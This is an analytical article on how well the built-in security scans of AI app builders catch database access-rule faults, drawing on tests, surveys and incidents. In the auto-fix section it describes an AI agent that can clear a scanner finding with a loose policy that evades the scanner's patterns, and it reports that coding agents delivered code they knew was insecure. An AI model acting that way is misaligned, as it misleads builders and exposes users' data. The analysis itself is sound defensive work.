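- The app has no fault. The owner-only rule is in place and the server code respects it.
- The fault is of a kind the scan doesn't look for. The policies are correct, but a server function sends any booking to anyone who asks for it by number, and only the automatic checks have run.
- The scan looks for this kind of fault and missed it. The policy is a variant of the always-true rule that doesn't match the scanner's patterns.
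- Somebody dismissed the finding earlier.
- The app has changed since the scan. The builder ran the advanced checks in March and added online payments in April.
- A check never ran, for instance because nobody has started the advanced checks.

The first case is the only one in which the clinic's data is safe from the faults a scan could find. Some of the other cases leave visible signs. Lovable ties each result to a version of the app, marks findings from an older version with a clock icon, and offers to rerun an outdated scan. If a scan has never run, its card shows "Not scanned yet". To see these signs, a builder has to open the Security view, a separate part of the project.

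Changes can also take effect between scans without a new version of the app. If someone edits a policy directly in Supabase's dashboard after the clinic has published, the new rule applies at once, but the next automatic check won't run until the clinic publishes again, which may be weeks later. When only members of a workspace can open an app, the advanced review lowers some findings from critical to warning, because outsiders can't reach the faulty code. If the clinic later opens the app to patients, those findings stay labeled as warnings until someone runs the review again.

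According to Lovable's guide, a builder can dismiss a finding by choosing one of three ready-made reasons ("This is intended", "I accept this risk" or "This is wrong") or writing a custom one. The finding then moves to the bottom of the list and no longer counts towards the total. Professionals need this option because fixed rules produce so many false alarms. Supabase expects most findings from one of its rules, about table names that signed-in users can discover, to describe something intentional. But the clinic's builder has to judge whether an always-true policy is intended, and may decide early on, when the table holds three invented patients and the policy may well be intended. The dismissal stays in place after real patients register, and the finding is still left out of the total.

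Security memory may extend the effect of such a decision. When a builder dismisses or accepts a finding, Lovable's agent stores that decision, and later scans use it to raise "fewer repeat flags". Lovable reports that in its own tests the feature reduced ignored findings by about 20% and increased accuracy, but doesn't say how it measured either. Ignored findings would fall if the scanner raised fewer false alarms, but also if it stopped reporting real problems that builders had been dismissing, and the 20% figure doesn't separate the two. The memory could hold a mistaken dismissal as easily as a correct statement of the clinic's purpose, and the scanner has no independent way to check which it has.

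### When a repair silences the check

Lovable also has an optional auto-fix setting, which a workspace can require for all its projects. When it is on, each time the builder asks for a change to the app, Lovable also tries to fix up to three of the latest critical database findings and vulnerable packages in the same response. Auto-fix only attempts repairs that Lovable considers safe, which include "common RLS mistakes", and it doesn't cover findings from the advanced checks.

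An RLS mistake can be hard to repair safely for the same reason it is hard to judge. Turning RLS on for the clinic's table satisfies rule 0013 but empties every patient's appointment list, so the repair also needs a policy. Lovable says that auto-fix makes "only non-breaking changes that keep your app working". An owner-only policy keeps the patients' page working but breaks the receptionist's screen. A policy that admits every signed-in user keeps both working but lets patients read each other's bookings. If the agent judges success by whether the app still works and the finding has gone, the looser policy does better.

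The newer rule against always-true policies would catch the crudest version of this, `using ( true )`. It might not catch the following test:

```sql
using ( (select auth.uid()) is not null )
```

This passes every row for any signed-in user, just as the always-true version for signed-in users does, but it isn't among the patterns Supabase lists. An agent could write it without trying to evade the scanner, because it reads like a sensible requirement that the user has an account.

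Supabase's guide to the Advisor contains an unintended example of a repair that clears a finding without fixing the fault. To illustrate rule 0006, the guide describes a company that wants employees to see the records of colleagues in their own department who rank below them. Two separate policies allow too much access because Postgres joins them with "or". The guide's solution merges them into a single policy, so the rule no longer fires. But the merged policy still joins its two conditions with "or", and it also reverses the comparison of ranks. Employees can now read the records of everyone in their department, and of everyone in the company at their own rank or above. The mistake is visible only because the guide says in plain English what the company wanted, and a scanner that checks only the finished policy lacks that information.

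How often auto-fix does something similar is unknown. Lovable's announcement doesn't say how many repaired policies were correct, or how many repairs removed a finding but left the data exposed. The company advises builders to review automated fixes and test their apps afterwards. For an RLS repair, that means reading the new policy and trying to fetch someone else's data. The clinic's builder turned to the platform's scan because they couldn't do either.

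## Tests of scanners against known faults

To measure a detection rate, a tester has to know which faults an app contains before the scan runs, and the simplest way is to plant them. To test Lovable's automatic checks, the tester could put the clinic's `bookings` table into each of its faulty states in turn and record which ones the scan reports. The tester would also need to include similar tables without faults, such as the housing association's `notices`, because a scan that flags every table would catch every fault without helping the builder tell which tables are faulty.

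Nobody seems to have published a test of any platform's built-in scan against known access-control faults, so the detection rate that matters most to the clinic is unknown. Anyone with an account could probably run such a test in a day or two. The closest studies either ran built-in scans on other kinds of faults or used other tools to look for access-control faults.

### Built-in scans on apps made for the test

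Hofesh (2025), in *Vibe Coding Security Risks*, comes closest to testing scanners against known access-control faults. He asked Lovable, Base44, Replit and the AI model Claude 4.5 to build a forum with logins, user roles and a database. He then attacked each forum with a dynamic testing product from Bright, which published his article on its site.

Replit's own scan reported no vulnerabilities in its forum, but Bright's tool reported eleven, four of them critical. They included ways around the login, broken access control, and a fault that lets a user fetch someone else's record by changing the ID in a request. If all eleven were real, Replit's scan detected none of them. Hofesh says the scan relied on Semgrep, which searches code for known bad patterns, so a poor result on access control is not surprising.

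Hofesh says Base44's checker rated harmless comment fields as a high concern and missed places where one ordinary user could reach another's data. It also missed SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a form and the app runs them. It is the only built-in scan covered here with evidence of both missed flaws and false alarms on the same app, though Hofesh doesn't count either. Bright's tool reported 22 issues in the Base44 forum and 18 in Lovable's. Hofesh doesn't report running Lovable's own scan.

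Bright profits if readers conclude that built-in scans miss many faults. Hofesh tested one app per platform and planted no faults, so the list of "known" faults is what Bright's tool reported. He doesn't describe anyone checking those findings by hand, and the list would omit any fault that both Bright's tool and the built-in scan missed. The Replit result is still a useful example of a clean result on an app that probably had serious faults, but it doesn't show how often this happens.

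Hofesh's figures also describe an older version of Replit's scan. According to Replit's *Agent security scans*, the current version combines a language model's analysis with Semgrep and a second static tool, HoundDog.ai. It maps the app's routes and data flows and builds a threat model (an account of who might attack the app and how) before it evaluates the findings. That design should do better on access control, but Hofesh's figures can't show by how much.

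OX Security's *Are AI App Builders Secure?* summarises a similar test of Lovable, Base44 and Bolt. The company asked each platform for a simple app and found built-in detection "inconsistent, incomplete, or missing entirely", but its summary gives no counts. Asking for a "secure" app did not solve the problem. In the full report, OX Security (2025) identifies the fault as cross-site scripting (XSS), in which a page runs code that a visitor typed into it. XSS is well understood and has a standard remedy, so uncertainty about the app's purpose can hardly explain why a scan misses it. But OX Security also sells a competing product, and its test does not cover who can read the clinic's bookings.

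### Replit's comparison on four pattern faults

In January 2026 Replit published a comparison of its rule-based scanner with the built-in AI scans of two unnamed competitors. In *How Replit Secures AI-Generated Code*, Feng found that scans relying only on a language model gave inconsistent results for code that works the same way. *Why AI Can't Audit Its Own Code, and What Should* (Sowers, 2026) gives the results for four known faults, with each scan run ten times on identical code.

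| Fault in the test code | Replit's rule-based scanner | Competitor A's AI scan | Competitor B's AI scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page that runs text a visitor typed (XSS) | Found | Found when asked about XSS, but not in every run | Missed |
| Secret key stored in a variable | Found | Missed | Found |
| Secret key written into the page's text | Found | Missed | Missed |
| Package with a known vulnerability | Found | Missed | Missed |

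The two AI scans seem to have missed these faults for different reasons. Neither had a live list of vulnerable packages to check the app's package against, a gap in coverage that a platform can close by adding a database lookup. Competitor B's scan did look for secret keys, since it found one in a variable, but it failed to detect the same key in the page's text. Replit's paper adds that just renaming the variable can change the model's interpretation.

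Replit sells the combined approach that its paper recommends, and it chose the four faults in the test, all of which are well suited to fixed rules. If it had instead used the two identical policies on `notices` and `bookings`, its rule-based scanner could not have told the sound one from the faulty one, but an AI reviewer might have. Replit acknowledges that the paper is an informal case study, that rules for authorization flaws are hard to write, and that a language model's reasoning can help with these flaws if a person guides it.

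Ten runs also sound like more evidence than they are. They show how steady a scan is on one piece of code. They do not amount to ten different faults, so "0 of 10" for the vulnerable package means that the scans missed one package ten times. Sowers reports no results on sound code, which leaves the false-alarm rate unknown for all three scanners. (He works for Pixee, which sells tools for sorting and fixing scanner findings.)

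### AI reviewers and access-control faults

Much better evidence on access control comes from researchers who used their own AI auditors. In *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications*, Deng, Fan and Meng (2026) collected open-source apps written almost entirely by Claude Code or Lovable and picked 200 that were live on the web. Four AI auditors read each app's code. Each auditor combined one of two coding agents, running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, with one of two sets of security instructions.

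The auditors produced 11,150 reports, an average of 56 per app. The researchers merged the many reports that described the same fault in different words and set aside faults that the AI hadn't introduced, which left 2,125 distinct candidates. Another AI agent then checked whether an attacker could trigger each one, often by sending a harmless request to the live app, and kept 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed these independently, and both judged 1,186 of them exploitable.

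Broken access control was the largest group, with 339 confirmed faults in 64% of the apps. Injection, which here includes XSS, accounted for 199 and faulty logins for 176. About three quarters of the access-control faults were in backend code. AI auditors can therefore find many faults of this kind, even if these faults depend on the app's purpose. In many cases the missing check was probably obvious from the rest of the code. One app, for example, checked for a key on its new server addresses but not on eleven older ones.

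How many faults did the auditors miss? Deng and colleagues tested this in two ways:

- They ran their method on Juice Shop, a deliberately insecure online shop with a maintained list of known faults, and it found 95.7% of them.
- Two outside security researchers audited 20 of the apps without seeing the AI reports, and found nothing that the auditors had missed.

The first figure is high, but it probably overstates how well the method works. People use Juice Shop for security training and have published many walkthroughs of its faults, which may be in a language model's training data. The researchers note that some of the faults became public after the models' training ended, which only partly addresses this concern. They also don't give a separate rate for access control.

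The second check found no misses in a sample of 20 apps, from which the researchers estimate a miss rate below 15%. They use a rule of thumb that when *n* trials produce no failures, the true failure rate is probably below 3/*n*, which here is 3/20. Because the sample was counted in apps, the limit most naturally describes the share of apps in which an outside reviewer would find something new. It doesn't cover faults that the human reviewers also missed.

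The 95.7% detection rate pools the results of four auditors, and none of the 800 audits used a platform's own scan, so it isn't the detection rate of a platform's AI review. Deng and colleagues don't report how any auditor performed alone. The audits took 128 hours of computing time, or just under ten minutes each. Lovable said its deep scan takes 3 to 13 minutes, so one audit may be roughly comparable in effort, but a builder who runs the scan once gets one reviewer instead of four.

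The study also included a small experiment on whether AI agents avoid faults when told to check their own work. For each of 70 confirmed faults, the researchers restored the app to its state before the fault appeared and asked an agent to build the same feature again, three times with each version of the request. With an ordinary request, the fault came back in 54 of 210 runs. When the request also told the agent to review its changes, the fault came back in 50, a difference small enough to be chance. Adding detailed security instructions reduced the number to 25. Asking for code "ready for production" reduced it to 23, even though that request didn't mention security.

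Across all conditions, the agent had acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code in about a fifth of the runs where a fault came back. This gives some reason to expect more from a separate review, since a reviewer whose only task is to report faults might well tell the builder about a fault that the model can already identify while writing the code.

### False alarms

Turning AI reports into reliable findings takes a lot of work. Of the 2,125 distinct candidates, 939 (44%) failed the later checks. Some of those may have been real weaknesses that nobody could exploit, so 44% is an upper estimate of the share that was wrong. Someone building a clinic's app, given the unchecked list, would have had to sort it without being able to trace code or send test requests.

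Rule-based tools don't necessarily do better. *The Agentic SDLC*, from the American insurer GEICO, cites a 2025 evaluation in which only 35.7% of static-analysis findings were correct. It adds that such tools miss complex authorization logic, so a builder may get many false alarms and still not be protected against the most important fault. The 35.7% figure is second-hand and doesn't measure any platform's scan.

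A long list of findings is not evidence of a high detection rate. In *Vibe Coding in Practice*, Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) ran one AI-based scanner on seven small prototypes, and it reported 970 issues, about 139 per prototype. They called 801 high severity. Deng and colleagues confirmed an average of six faults per app. The prototypes may have been much worse than Deng's apps, or most of the 970 may have been noise or repeats. Waseem and colleagues had no list of known faults to compare with, so we can't tell from their study which explanation is right.

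### Whether an AI reviewer gives the same answer twice

A language model usually chooses each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different output. *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025), by the security firm Trail of Bits, points out that updating a model changes its behaviour even with the randomness setting at zero. It discusses code generation, but a model's security review is also generated text, so a platform that updates the model behind its scan could get a different result for an unchanged app.

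There are few direct measurements of whether repeated scans find the same fault. In Replit's comparison, Competitor A's scan found the XSS fault in some runs but not in others, and found it less reliably when the prompt asked only for security issues in general. Deng and colleagues tested an agent writing code, rather than reviewing it, and repeated every combination of fault and conditions three times. In 22% of the combinations, the agent wrote the fault in at least one run and avoided it in at least one other. None of these studies measured whether a reviewer that finds an access-control fault once will find it again.

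Suppose a reviewer catches the clinic's faulty policy in half its runs, independently each time. Three runs would all miss it only one time in eight. But a builder who reruns the scan until the warning disappears has a seven in eight chance of getting a clean result within three tries, even though the policy hasn't changed. More runs also won't find a fault that the reviewer never detects, like the key in the page's text.

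GitHub Security Lab has a framework for making AI audits more systematic. It splits an audit into set tasks and reuses the same prompt for each component of the software, changing only the details. This should make the model less likely to skip a component, though it doesn't guarantee the same judgment each time.

Sowers concludes from Replit's results that a scan whose answers change can't be "the check of record". That is reasonable for vulnerable packages, where a rule can give the right answer every time, but less convincing for access control. The June 2024 database rules would have passed the clinic's always-true policy on every run. A reviewer that catches it half the time is unreliable but still better, provided the builder doesn't treat one clean run as proof.

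### The website seals of 2014

The experiment closest in design to the missing test is *Clubbing Seals* (2014). Security companies used to sell seals, small badges that an online shop could display to show that it had passed the company's automated scan. Van Goethem, Piessens and colleagues built a web shop on outdated software, added faults until it had twelve, and bought seals or signed up for free trials from eight providers.

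The best provider found five of the eleven faults it claimed to look for, or 45.5%, and two found none. The count is twelve for the four providers that offered to detect malware and eleven for the others. Across all eight providers, the scans made 22 of 92 possible detections, or 24%. Only half the providers found what the researchers called a textbook SQL injection. The experiment did not measure false alarms.

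The two providers that found nothing had only listed the server's open ports and looked for certain files, using tools that weren't designed to find faults in web applications. Limited checks also caused other misses. One SQL injection could be reached only through code that runs in the visitor's browser, and only the two providers whose scanners ran that code found it.

Buying more seals would have helped, but all eight scans together still missed four of the twelve faults. Three ordinary commercial scanners, which the researchers ran for comparison, found five, five and six of the eleven faults that applied to them. Most of the seal providers therefore did worse than the commercial scanners, though even the best of those found only slightly more than half of the faults.

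The researchers also asked 1,000 real shops and other sites with seals for permission to attack them by hand. Nine agreed. The researchers spent at most one working day on each site and found severe faults in seven. All nine were displaying a seal at the time, though nine volunteers are too few to represent all sites with seals. At another shop, the request for permission caused a database error because the contact form treated the apostrophe in "don't" as part of a command.

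None of the twelve planted faults was a missing check on which customer may see which records. Most of the providers could hardly have found such a fault, because only two of the ten studied offered to scan the part of a site behind a login. When the researchers signed in, they could order goods at prices they chose in three of the four shops they examined. The experiment is strong evidence that a company can sell a clean result from a weak scan. Its rates of 24% and 45.5% are for the scanners and faults of 2014, so it would be wrong to apply them to Lovable or Replit.

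### What a detection rate implies for an app that passed

A detection rate is the share of faulty apps that a scan flags. A builder whose app passed needs to know how likely it is to be faulty anyway, which also depends on how common the fault is and how often the scan flags sound apps.

Suppose, for illustration, that 100 of 1,000 apps have one fault each. A scan flags 60 of these and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 sound apps. The other 850 apps pass, and 40 of them are faulty. An app that passes therefore has a 4.7% chance of being faulty, about half the 10% chance it had before the scan. This figure is different from the scan's miss rate, which is the share of faulty apps that it fails to flag, here 40%.

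A false alarm rate can be the share of sound apps that a scan flags or the share of its flags that are wrong. The scan in this calculation flags 10% of sound apps, but 60% of its flags (90 of 150) are wrong. The figures from GEICO and from Deng and colleagues measure the share of flags that are wrong, so they can't be used as the 10%.

In general, if *p* is the share of apps with a fault, *d* the detection rate and *f* the share of sound apps that the scan flags, then:

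remaining risk = *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)]

The top of the fraction is the faulty apps that pass, and the bottom is all apps that pass. A clean result lowers the risk only if the scan flags faulty apps more often than sound ones (*d* > *f*).

| Illustrative case, per 1,000 apps | Faulty apps caught | Sound apps flagged | Apps that pass | Faulty apps among those that pass | Remaining risk |
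|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty, scan catches 60% | 60 | 90 | 850 | 40 | 4.7% |
| 100 faulty, all outside the scan's coverage | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 640 faulty, scan catches 60% | 384 | 36 | 580 | 256 | 44% |

In the second case, every fault is a kind the scan doesn't check for, so it flags nothing. All 1,000 apps pass and the risk stays at 10%. The builder sees the same clean result as in the first case, but here it gives no information about the fault.

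The third case uses 64%, the share of apps in which Deng and colleagues found broken access control. Their sample came from public code on GitHub and included minor faults, so this figure may be too high for apps in general. But if the true share is near 64% and a scan catches 60% of faulty apps, an app that passes the scan still has a close to even chance of being faulty.

An overall detection rate can hide a scan's failure to detect one kind of fault. Suppose that 60 of the 100 faulty apps have injection faults and the other 40 have access-rule faults, and that the scan catches every injection fault and no access-rule fault. Its overall rate is 60%, and the risk of any fault after a clean result is again 4.7%. But every remaining fault is an access-rule fault, and the risk of one has risen from 4% before the scan (40 in 1,000) to 4.7% after it (40 in 850). The clinic mainly wants to know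 whether patients can read each other's bookings, and that risk is slightly higher after a clean result because the scan flagged other apps but none with access-rule faults.

The overall rate also depends on the mixture of faults in the test. Sowers reports that the security firm Tenzai found 69 vulnerabilities in apps built by five AI coding agents, and that authorization faults were common but none of the 69 was an exploitable SQL injection or XSS fault. Deng and colleagues found injection faults in 54% of their apps. A scanner that is good at finding injection faults but poor at finding access control faults would score well on their apps and badly on the ones Tenzai tested.

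These calculations allow each app at most one fault and stop at the first scan. In practice, builders repair what the scan reports and run it again. Suppose that, in the first case, the builders of the 60 apps caught repair the fault, and the builders of the 90 sound apps that were flagged dismiss the false alarms. All 1,000 apps then pass, and 40 are faulty. But Deng and colleagues found a median of six faults in the apps that had any. If each of the 60 repaired apps had a second fault outside the scan's coverage, 100 of the 1,000 would still be faulty, and the risk would be back at 10%.

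## Exposed apps found since the scans arrived

The risk that remains after a clean scan depends partly on how many live apps have the fault. Since Lovable released its first scan in April 2025, several security firms have searched publicly accessible apps for exposed data. They had roughly the access of a stranger with a browser, so they could see what data an app exposed but not what its builder saw before publishing.

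### Crissy Field's 159,041 Lovable projects

Crissy Field is a Hamburg company that develops software, offers consulting and researches data security. In November 2026 it published a survey of Lovable apps, which the German business daily Handelsblatt also covered. The researchers took their list of apps from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. According to Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages*, they sent only read requests, using the same key that each page gives to every visitor. They narrowed the list in four steps:

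- They identified 159,041 Lovable projects.
- Of these, 34,545 used Supabase.
- Of those, 24,664 returned database records when the page loaded, without a login.
- Of those, 7,403 (30%) had readable records containing email addresses, spread over more than 10,500 tables.

The researchers started with 159,041 projects and dropped 124,496 of them at the next step, after detecting no database. Those projects may have had no database, or one that the researchers' method missed. A headline that gives 159,041 as the number of exposed apps is therefore wrong.

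The 24,664 isn't a count of leaks either, because a public page often has to load data, such as a restaurant's menu, before anyone signs in. Cybernews nonetheless calls the findings "devastating" and stresses that these databases required no login.

The 7,403 is closer to what most people mean by exposure, but Crissy Field doesn't call the 30% a leak rate, and it would be a poor one. Some email addresses are meant to be public, such as those in a club's list of committee members. The count can also miss serious leaks. The clinic's `bookings` table holds names, phone numbers and reasons for visits, but no email addresses. If that table had an always-true rule, the clinic would be leaking medical details but wouldn't be counted unless another readable table contained an email address. The researchers also sent their requests without logging in, so, like Palmer and Low, they would have missed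 any fault that takes an account to exploit. The 7,403 probably includes some sound apps and leaves out some leaking ones, and it's hard to say which error is larger.

Some individual finds are much less ambiguous, because it is very unlikely that anyone meant to publish the data. One service provider's database returned more than 1,000 passport records with nationalities and expiry dates. A lifestyle forum exposed over 200,000 chat messages and 80,000 user profiles, and a property management company exposed AI-written summaries of its internal emails about tenants and owners. Serious exposure of the kind Palmer described was still easy to find a year and a half after the first scan.

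These findings can't be generalized to Lovable as a whole. The company reports more than 50 million projects, so the 159,041 are about 0.3% of them, and they aren't a random sample. A web archive mostly contains pages that other pages link to, so it probably leaves out many abandoned experiments and many small working apps whose addresses only a few customers know.

Lovable replied that this was a known, industry-wide problem with how people configure Supabase. A larger survey from two months earlier provides decent evidence that the problem is industry-wide.

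### UpGuard's 16,326 databases

UpGuard (2026) sells cyber risk software that can warn customers about misconfigurations and overly broad permissions, so it has a commercial interest in reporting exposed databases. In September 2026 the company reported on about 300,000 domains that showed signs of using Supabase. Its researchers had found them through BuiltWith, which identifies the software behind websites, and through the JavaScript files of sites in Google's Chrome UX Report. According to Clubic's *Plus de 16 000 bases de données Supabase exposent des données personnelles*, they then tried to read a table called `users` on each domain. They were able to read tables in 16,326 databases.

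More than half of those databases contained signs of personal data, and a smaller share held passwords or login tokens. Infobae's *Hallan 16 mil bases de datos de Supabase que exponen contraseñas* (2026) describes the database of an African government's consulate in France, which held records of 25,000 people, including the emergency housing where each of them lived. Origo's *Több mint 16 ezer adatbázis maradt nyitva* (2026) reports that a Canadian immigration service had left nearly 5,000 user records open, 884 of which contained passwords in plain text.

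UpGuard traced some of the exposures to databases where nobody had turned on row-level security (RLS). AI coding agents usually create tables through Supabase's API, which doesn't turn RLS on by default. UpGuard traced others to developers who had turned RLS on but written bad rules, or who had treated the public key as if it were secret.

The databases with bad rules matter most for judging scans, but Clubic says only that they made up part of the total, not how many there were. Wiz's *common security risks in vibe coded apps* also reports that developers often write overly permissive policies, so the fault does occur in real apps.

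The missing number would help show whether a scan could have caught these databases. If nearly all of the 16,326 had RLS off, even the 2024 version of Supabase's rules would have flagged most of them, and the question would be why nobody ran the check or acted on it. If a large share had RLS on with an always-true policy, a scan using those older rules would have passed them.

UpGuard's survey is weaker evidence about built-in scans because it wasn't limited to apps from the platforms that have them. Clubic quotes the researchers as saying that AI coding agents had built these sites without people being aware of the configuration. But according to Origo, they cautioned that the study doesn't show that all of the 16,326 systems were made with AI. Clubic names Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex as the leading agents that create tables through the API. A developer can use either of them without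 publishing through Lovable, so platforms may never have scanned many of these databases.

The press coverage is also not fully reliable on smaller details. Clubic and Infobae both credit the 2025 disclosure to a "Matt Turner", but it was Matt Palmer, as Albergotti reported at the time.

### Counting faults, and counting open apps

Escape, which sells automated security testing, scanned about 5,600 publicly deployed AI-built apps in 2025. It reported more than 2,000 high-impact vulnerabilities, over 400 exposed secrets and tokens, and about 175 cases of exposed personal data. One app can have many vulnerabilities, so the share of apps affected could be lower than the 36% you get by dividing 2,000 by 5,600. If each affected app had five, for example, only 400 apps would be affected, or about 7%.

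Red Access, whose products help companies control what employees do on the web, was researching "shadow AI" for its customers when it found its cases. (Shadow AI is AI that staff use without telling the IT department.) In May 2026 it reported more than 380,000 publicly accessible web assets on Lovable, Replit, Base44 and Netlify. Accounts of what it found among them differ:

- Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) put the number with sensitive corporate data at about 5,000.
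- WIRED reported that more than 5,000 apps had essentially no login or other security, and that close to 2,000 of these appeared to expose private data, according to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*.
- The Hacker News' *What 2,000 Exposed Vibe-Coded Apps Reveal About the Limits* (2026), which reads like promotion for Red Access, says that roughly 5,000 looked corporate and more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data.

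Depending on the account, the 5,000 are sensitive apps, apps without a login, or apps that looked corporate. The last two accounts both put the number of apps with sensitive data at around 2,000, about 0.5% of the 380,000, so that seems the safer figure to use.

Lovable said the report it received contained no web addresses or technical details that would let it investigate. Base44 accused Red Access of withholding the addresses, and said that two of the apps were "deliberately set to public by their owners". Both companies have a reason to play down the report, but without the addresses, outsiders can't tell how many of the 2,000 owners also chose to make their apps public.

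Red Access also seems to have been looking at a different kind of fault from the one on the clinic's `bookings` table. According to WIRED, anyone who typed the right address could open these apps and view their contents. If an app was supposed to be public, its policies might match the page perfectly. A sales team's internal dashboard without a login has a serious problem, but a scan could identify it only with information that the dashboard is internal. Most websites are open to everyone, so openness alone is weak evidence of a fault.

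### Why the rates don't form a trend

The rates published in surveys from 2025 and 2026 don't show whether exposure has fallen since the scans arrived, because each firm counted different things in a different population.

The share of apps counted as exposed varies widely with the definition, even within one survey. Symbiotic Security's *we scanned 1 072 vibe coded apps 98 had security flaws* found at least one vulnerability in 98% of 1,072 sites, and the security vendor used that figure in its headline. It found a critical or high vulnerability in 29% of the sites and a critical one in 16%. Only 39 sites, or 3.6%, had tables that anyone with the public key could read in full.

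Symbiotic Security also says that 172 sites let anyone delete records without logging in, more than four times as many as let anyone read whole tables. This is strange because people protecting their data usually restrict deletion first. One possible explanation is that when policies protect every row, a Supabase database can accept a delete request, delete nothing, and return no error. A tester who took the lack of an error as proof would count a protected app as exposed. Confirming the flaw requires deleting something, which a tester can't responsibly do to a stranger's data.

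The table below compares that 3.6% with the results of the other surveys. One of them, by the penetration-testing company Modern Pentest, examined 107 Lovable-built start-ups from the incubator Y Combinator, according to Clubic.

| Survey | Starting point | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Palmer and Low, March 2025 | 1,645 apps in Lovable's showcase | 170 apps whose homepage requests returned too much | 10.3% |
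| Modern Pentest | 107 start-ups | Start-ups exposing personal data | 28% |
| Symbiotic Security | 1,072 AI-built sites | 39 sites with tables anyone could read in full | 3.6% |
| UpGuard, September 2026 | About 300,000 domains with signs of Supabase | 16,326 databases with readable tables | About 5.4% |
| Crissy Field, November 2026 | 34,545 Lovable projects using Supabase | 7,403 projects with readable email addresses | 21.4% |

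The exposure figures from Palmer and Low (10.3% in March 2025), UpGuard (5.4% in September 2026) and Crissy Field (21.4% in November) can't show whether exposure rose or fell after the scans arrived, because each was calculated differently. Palmer and Low included apps that had no database, which lowers their rate, while Crissy Field left such apps out. Dividing Crissy Field's count of 7,403 by all 159,041 projects gives 4.7%, which would suggest that exposure had halved since March 2025. UpGuard's figure isn't quite a rate, because it divides a number of databases by a number of domains, and several domains can share one database.

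The Next Web's *Lovable left thousands of projects exposed for 48 days* says that 91.5% of vibe-coded apps had at least one flaw related to AI hallucination in the first quarter of 2026. Rentier Digital's *vibe coded apps security vulnerabilities*, on a personal blog, claims that a company called GuardMint found a hole in 183 of 200 apps in an internal audit that quarter, which is also 91.5%. If the first figure comes from that audit, a claim about vibe-coded apps in general is based on one company's audit of 200.

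Even a repeat of the same survey would need careful interpretation, because Crissy Field tested what was online in late 2026, whatever its age. An app published in February 2025 and never updated may still be exposed without any scan having examined it. As such apps accumulate, the number of exposed apps can keep growing even if every new one is safe.

A better comparison would apply the same test to apps published shortly before and shortly after 24 April 2025. If the scan worked well, the share of exposed apps should drop at that date. Later periods would be harder to interpret, because Supabase changed its defaults and the AI models that write the code improved.

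### An app with 16 faults and a free scan

Lovable cited its security scan as part of its defence after a researcher, Taimur Khan, reported 16 faults in an education app in February 2026. Lovable had featured the app in its showcase. The faults exposed more than 18,000 users, and some of the accounts belonged to people at UC Berkeley and UC Davis, according to Rentier Digital.

One of the faults was an access check that worked backwards. It locked out legitimate users and let in people who hadn't signed in. In the clinic's database, a policy with the same mistake might look like this:

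```sql
create policy "Check sign-in"
on bookings for select
using ( (select auth.uid()) is null );
```

`auth.uid()` is empty for a visitor who hasn't signed in, so the policy shows the bookings to anyone who is signed out and hides them from signed-in patients. The builder presumably meant "is not null", which would also have been too loose. The app would still pass a program that checks only that RLS is on and that a policy exists, refers to the user's identity, and isn't always true.

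In Khan's case, the backwards check was in the app's authentication function. Finding it by reading the code would take a person or language model that could follow what the function does. A dynamic test would need much less understanding, since a single request from a visitor without an account would show the problem.

Lovable responded that every project includes a free security scan before publishing. According to Rankiteo's *Supabase and Lovable*, a summary of The Register's reporting, the company also said that it didn't host the vulnerable database and that the app's creator was working on the faults. Lovable had also contacted the owner.

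A free scan was available, but as with Linkable, it is unclear whether the builder never ran it, published despite its warnings, or got a clean result. Lovable's reply mentioned the recommendations that scans make before publication, which could mean that this builder had received some. Only the scan's output for this version of the app would settle the question.

The answer may also differ from fault to fault. Rentier Digital says the app had no row-level security. Even the 2024 rules would have caught that, so a scan that examined the database should have reported it. The backwards function is much harder for a scan to catch. It's quite possible that the builder received a correct warning about the tables but none about the function. Fixing the tables and rerunning the scan might then have produced a clean result with the backwards function still in place.

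So the case can't be counted as false reassurance. It does show how hard the label is to apply, because "the scan missed it" and "the builder ignored it" could both be true of the same app.

### The April 2026 flaw in Lovable itself

The clinic's data can also leak through a fault outside its app. In April 2026 a researcher who posts on X as @weezerOSINT reported that anyone with a free Lovable account could read source code, login credentials and chat histories from other people's projects. It took only a few requests, according to Techzine's *Lovable under fire over data breach*.

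The fault was broken object level authorization, in which a server returns a record without properly checking whether the user has the right to it. The clinic's policy for signed-in users had essentially the same flaw, but this one was in Lovable's own service, and the records were its customers' projects.

Lovable first said there had been no data breach, because what others could see depended on the settings for public projects. It then published a longer explanation and admitted its first answer had been inadequate. Many users had assumed that "public" applied only to the published app, but it could also cover the chats in which they had told the AI what to build.

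The Stack's *lovable spews user data says chats were meant to be publicly accessible* describes the history of the fault that Lovable gave in its explanation. Lovable had made projects and chats private by default by December 2025. In February 2026, while reorganising permissions on its servers, it "accidentally re-enabled access to chats on public projects". On 3 March, someone reported the problem through HackerOne, a service that passes researchers' reports to companies. Lovable says the report went no further because the people handling it thought the chats were meant to be visible.

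The researcher disputes part of this history, saying that Lovable added ownership checks for new projects but left existing ones open. When he compared two projects by the same developer on the same day, the server refused his request for the new one but returned all the source code for the older one. The 48 days in The Next Web's headline fit the time from the HackerOne report to the public disclosure, but by Lovable's dates the chats had been readable for longer, since February. Lovable says it has since fixed the problem.

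A scan of the clinic's app couldn't be expected to find any of this, because it inspects the app's code and database settings, which could have been perfect. Yet if the project was public and its builder had pasted the database's secret key into a chat or left it in the code, a stranger could have copied the key and read every booking despite the owner-only policy.

The HackerOne report correctly described the fault, but Lovable's reviewers decided that the behaviour was intentional. The clinic's builder makes the same kind of decision when dismissing a scan finding with "This is intended". The reviewers were wrong about their own product, even though they presumably knew far more about access control than someone who runs a clinic.

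### What nobody can see from outside

The surveys and cases leave little doubt that exposed apps and built-in scans have coexisted since April 2025. To show that the scans gave false reassurance, a researcher would also need to know which exposed apps had been scanned, what the scans reported and what the builders did next.

Outside surveys aren't designed to collect scan results. Cybernews reports none for any of Crissy Field's 7,403 projects. UpGuard tried to read database tables, which doesn't reveal a project's history of security checks. Lovable keeps that history in the project's Security view, which strangers can't open, so researchers would have to get it from the builders or the platform.

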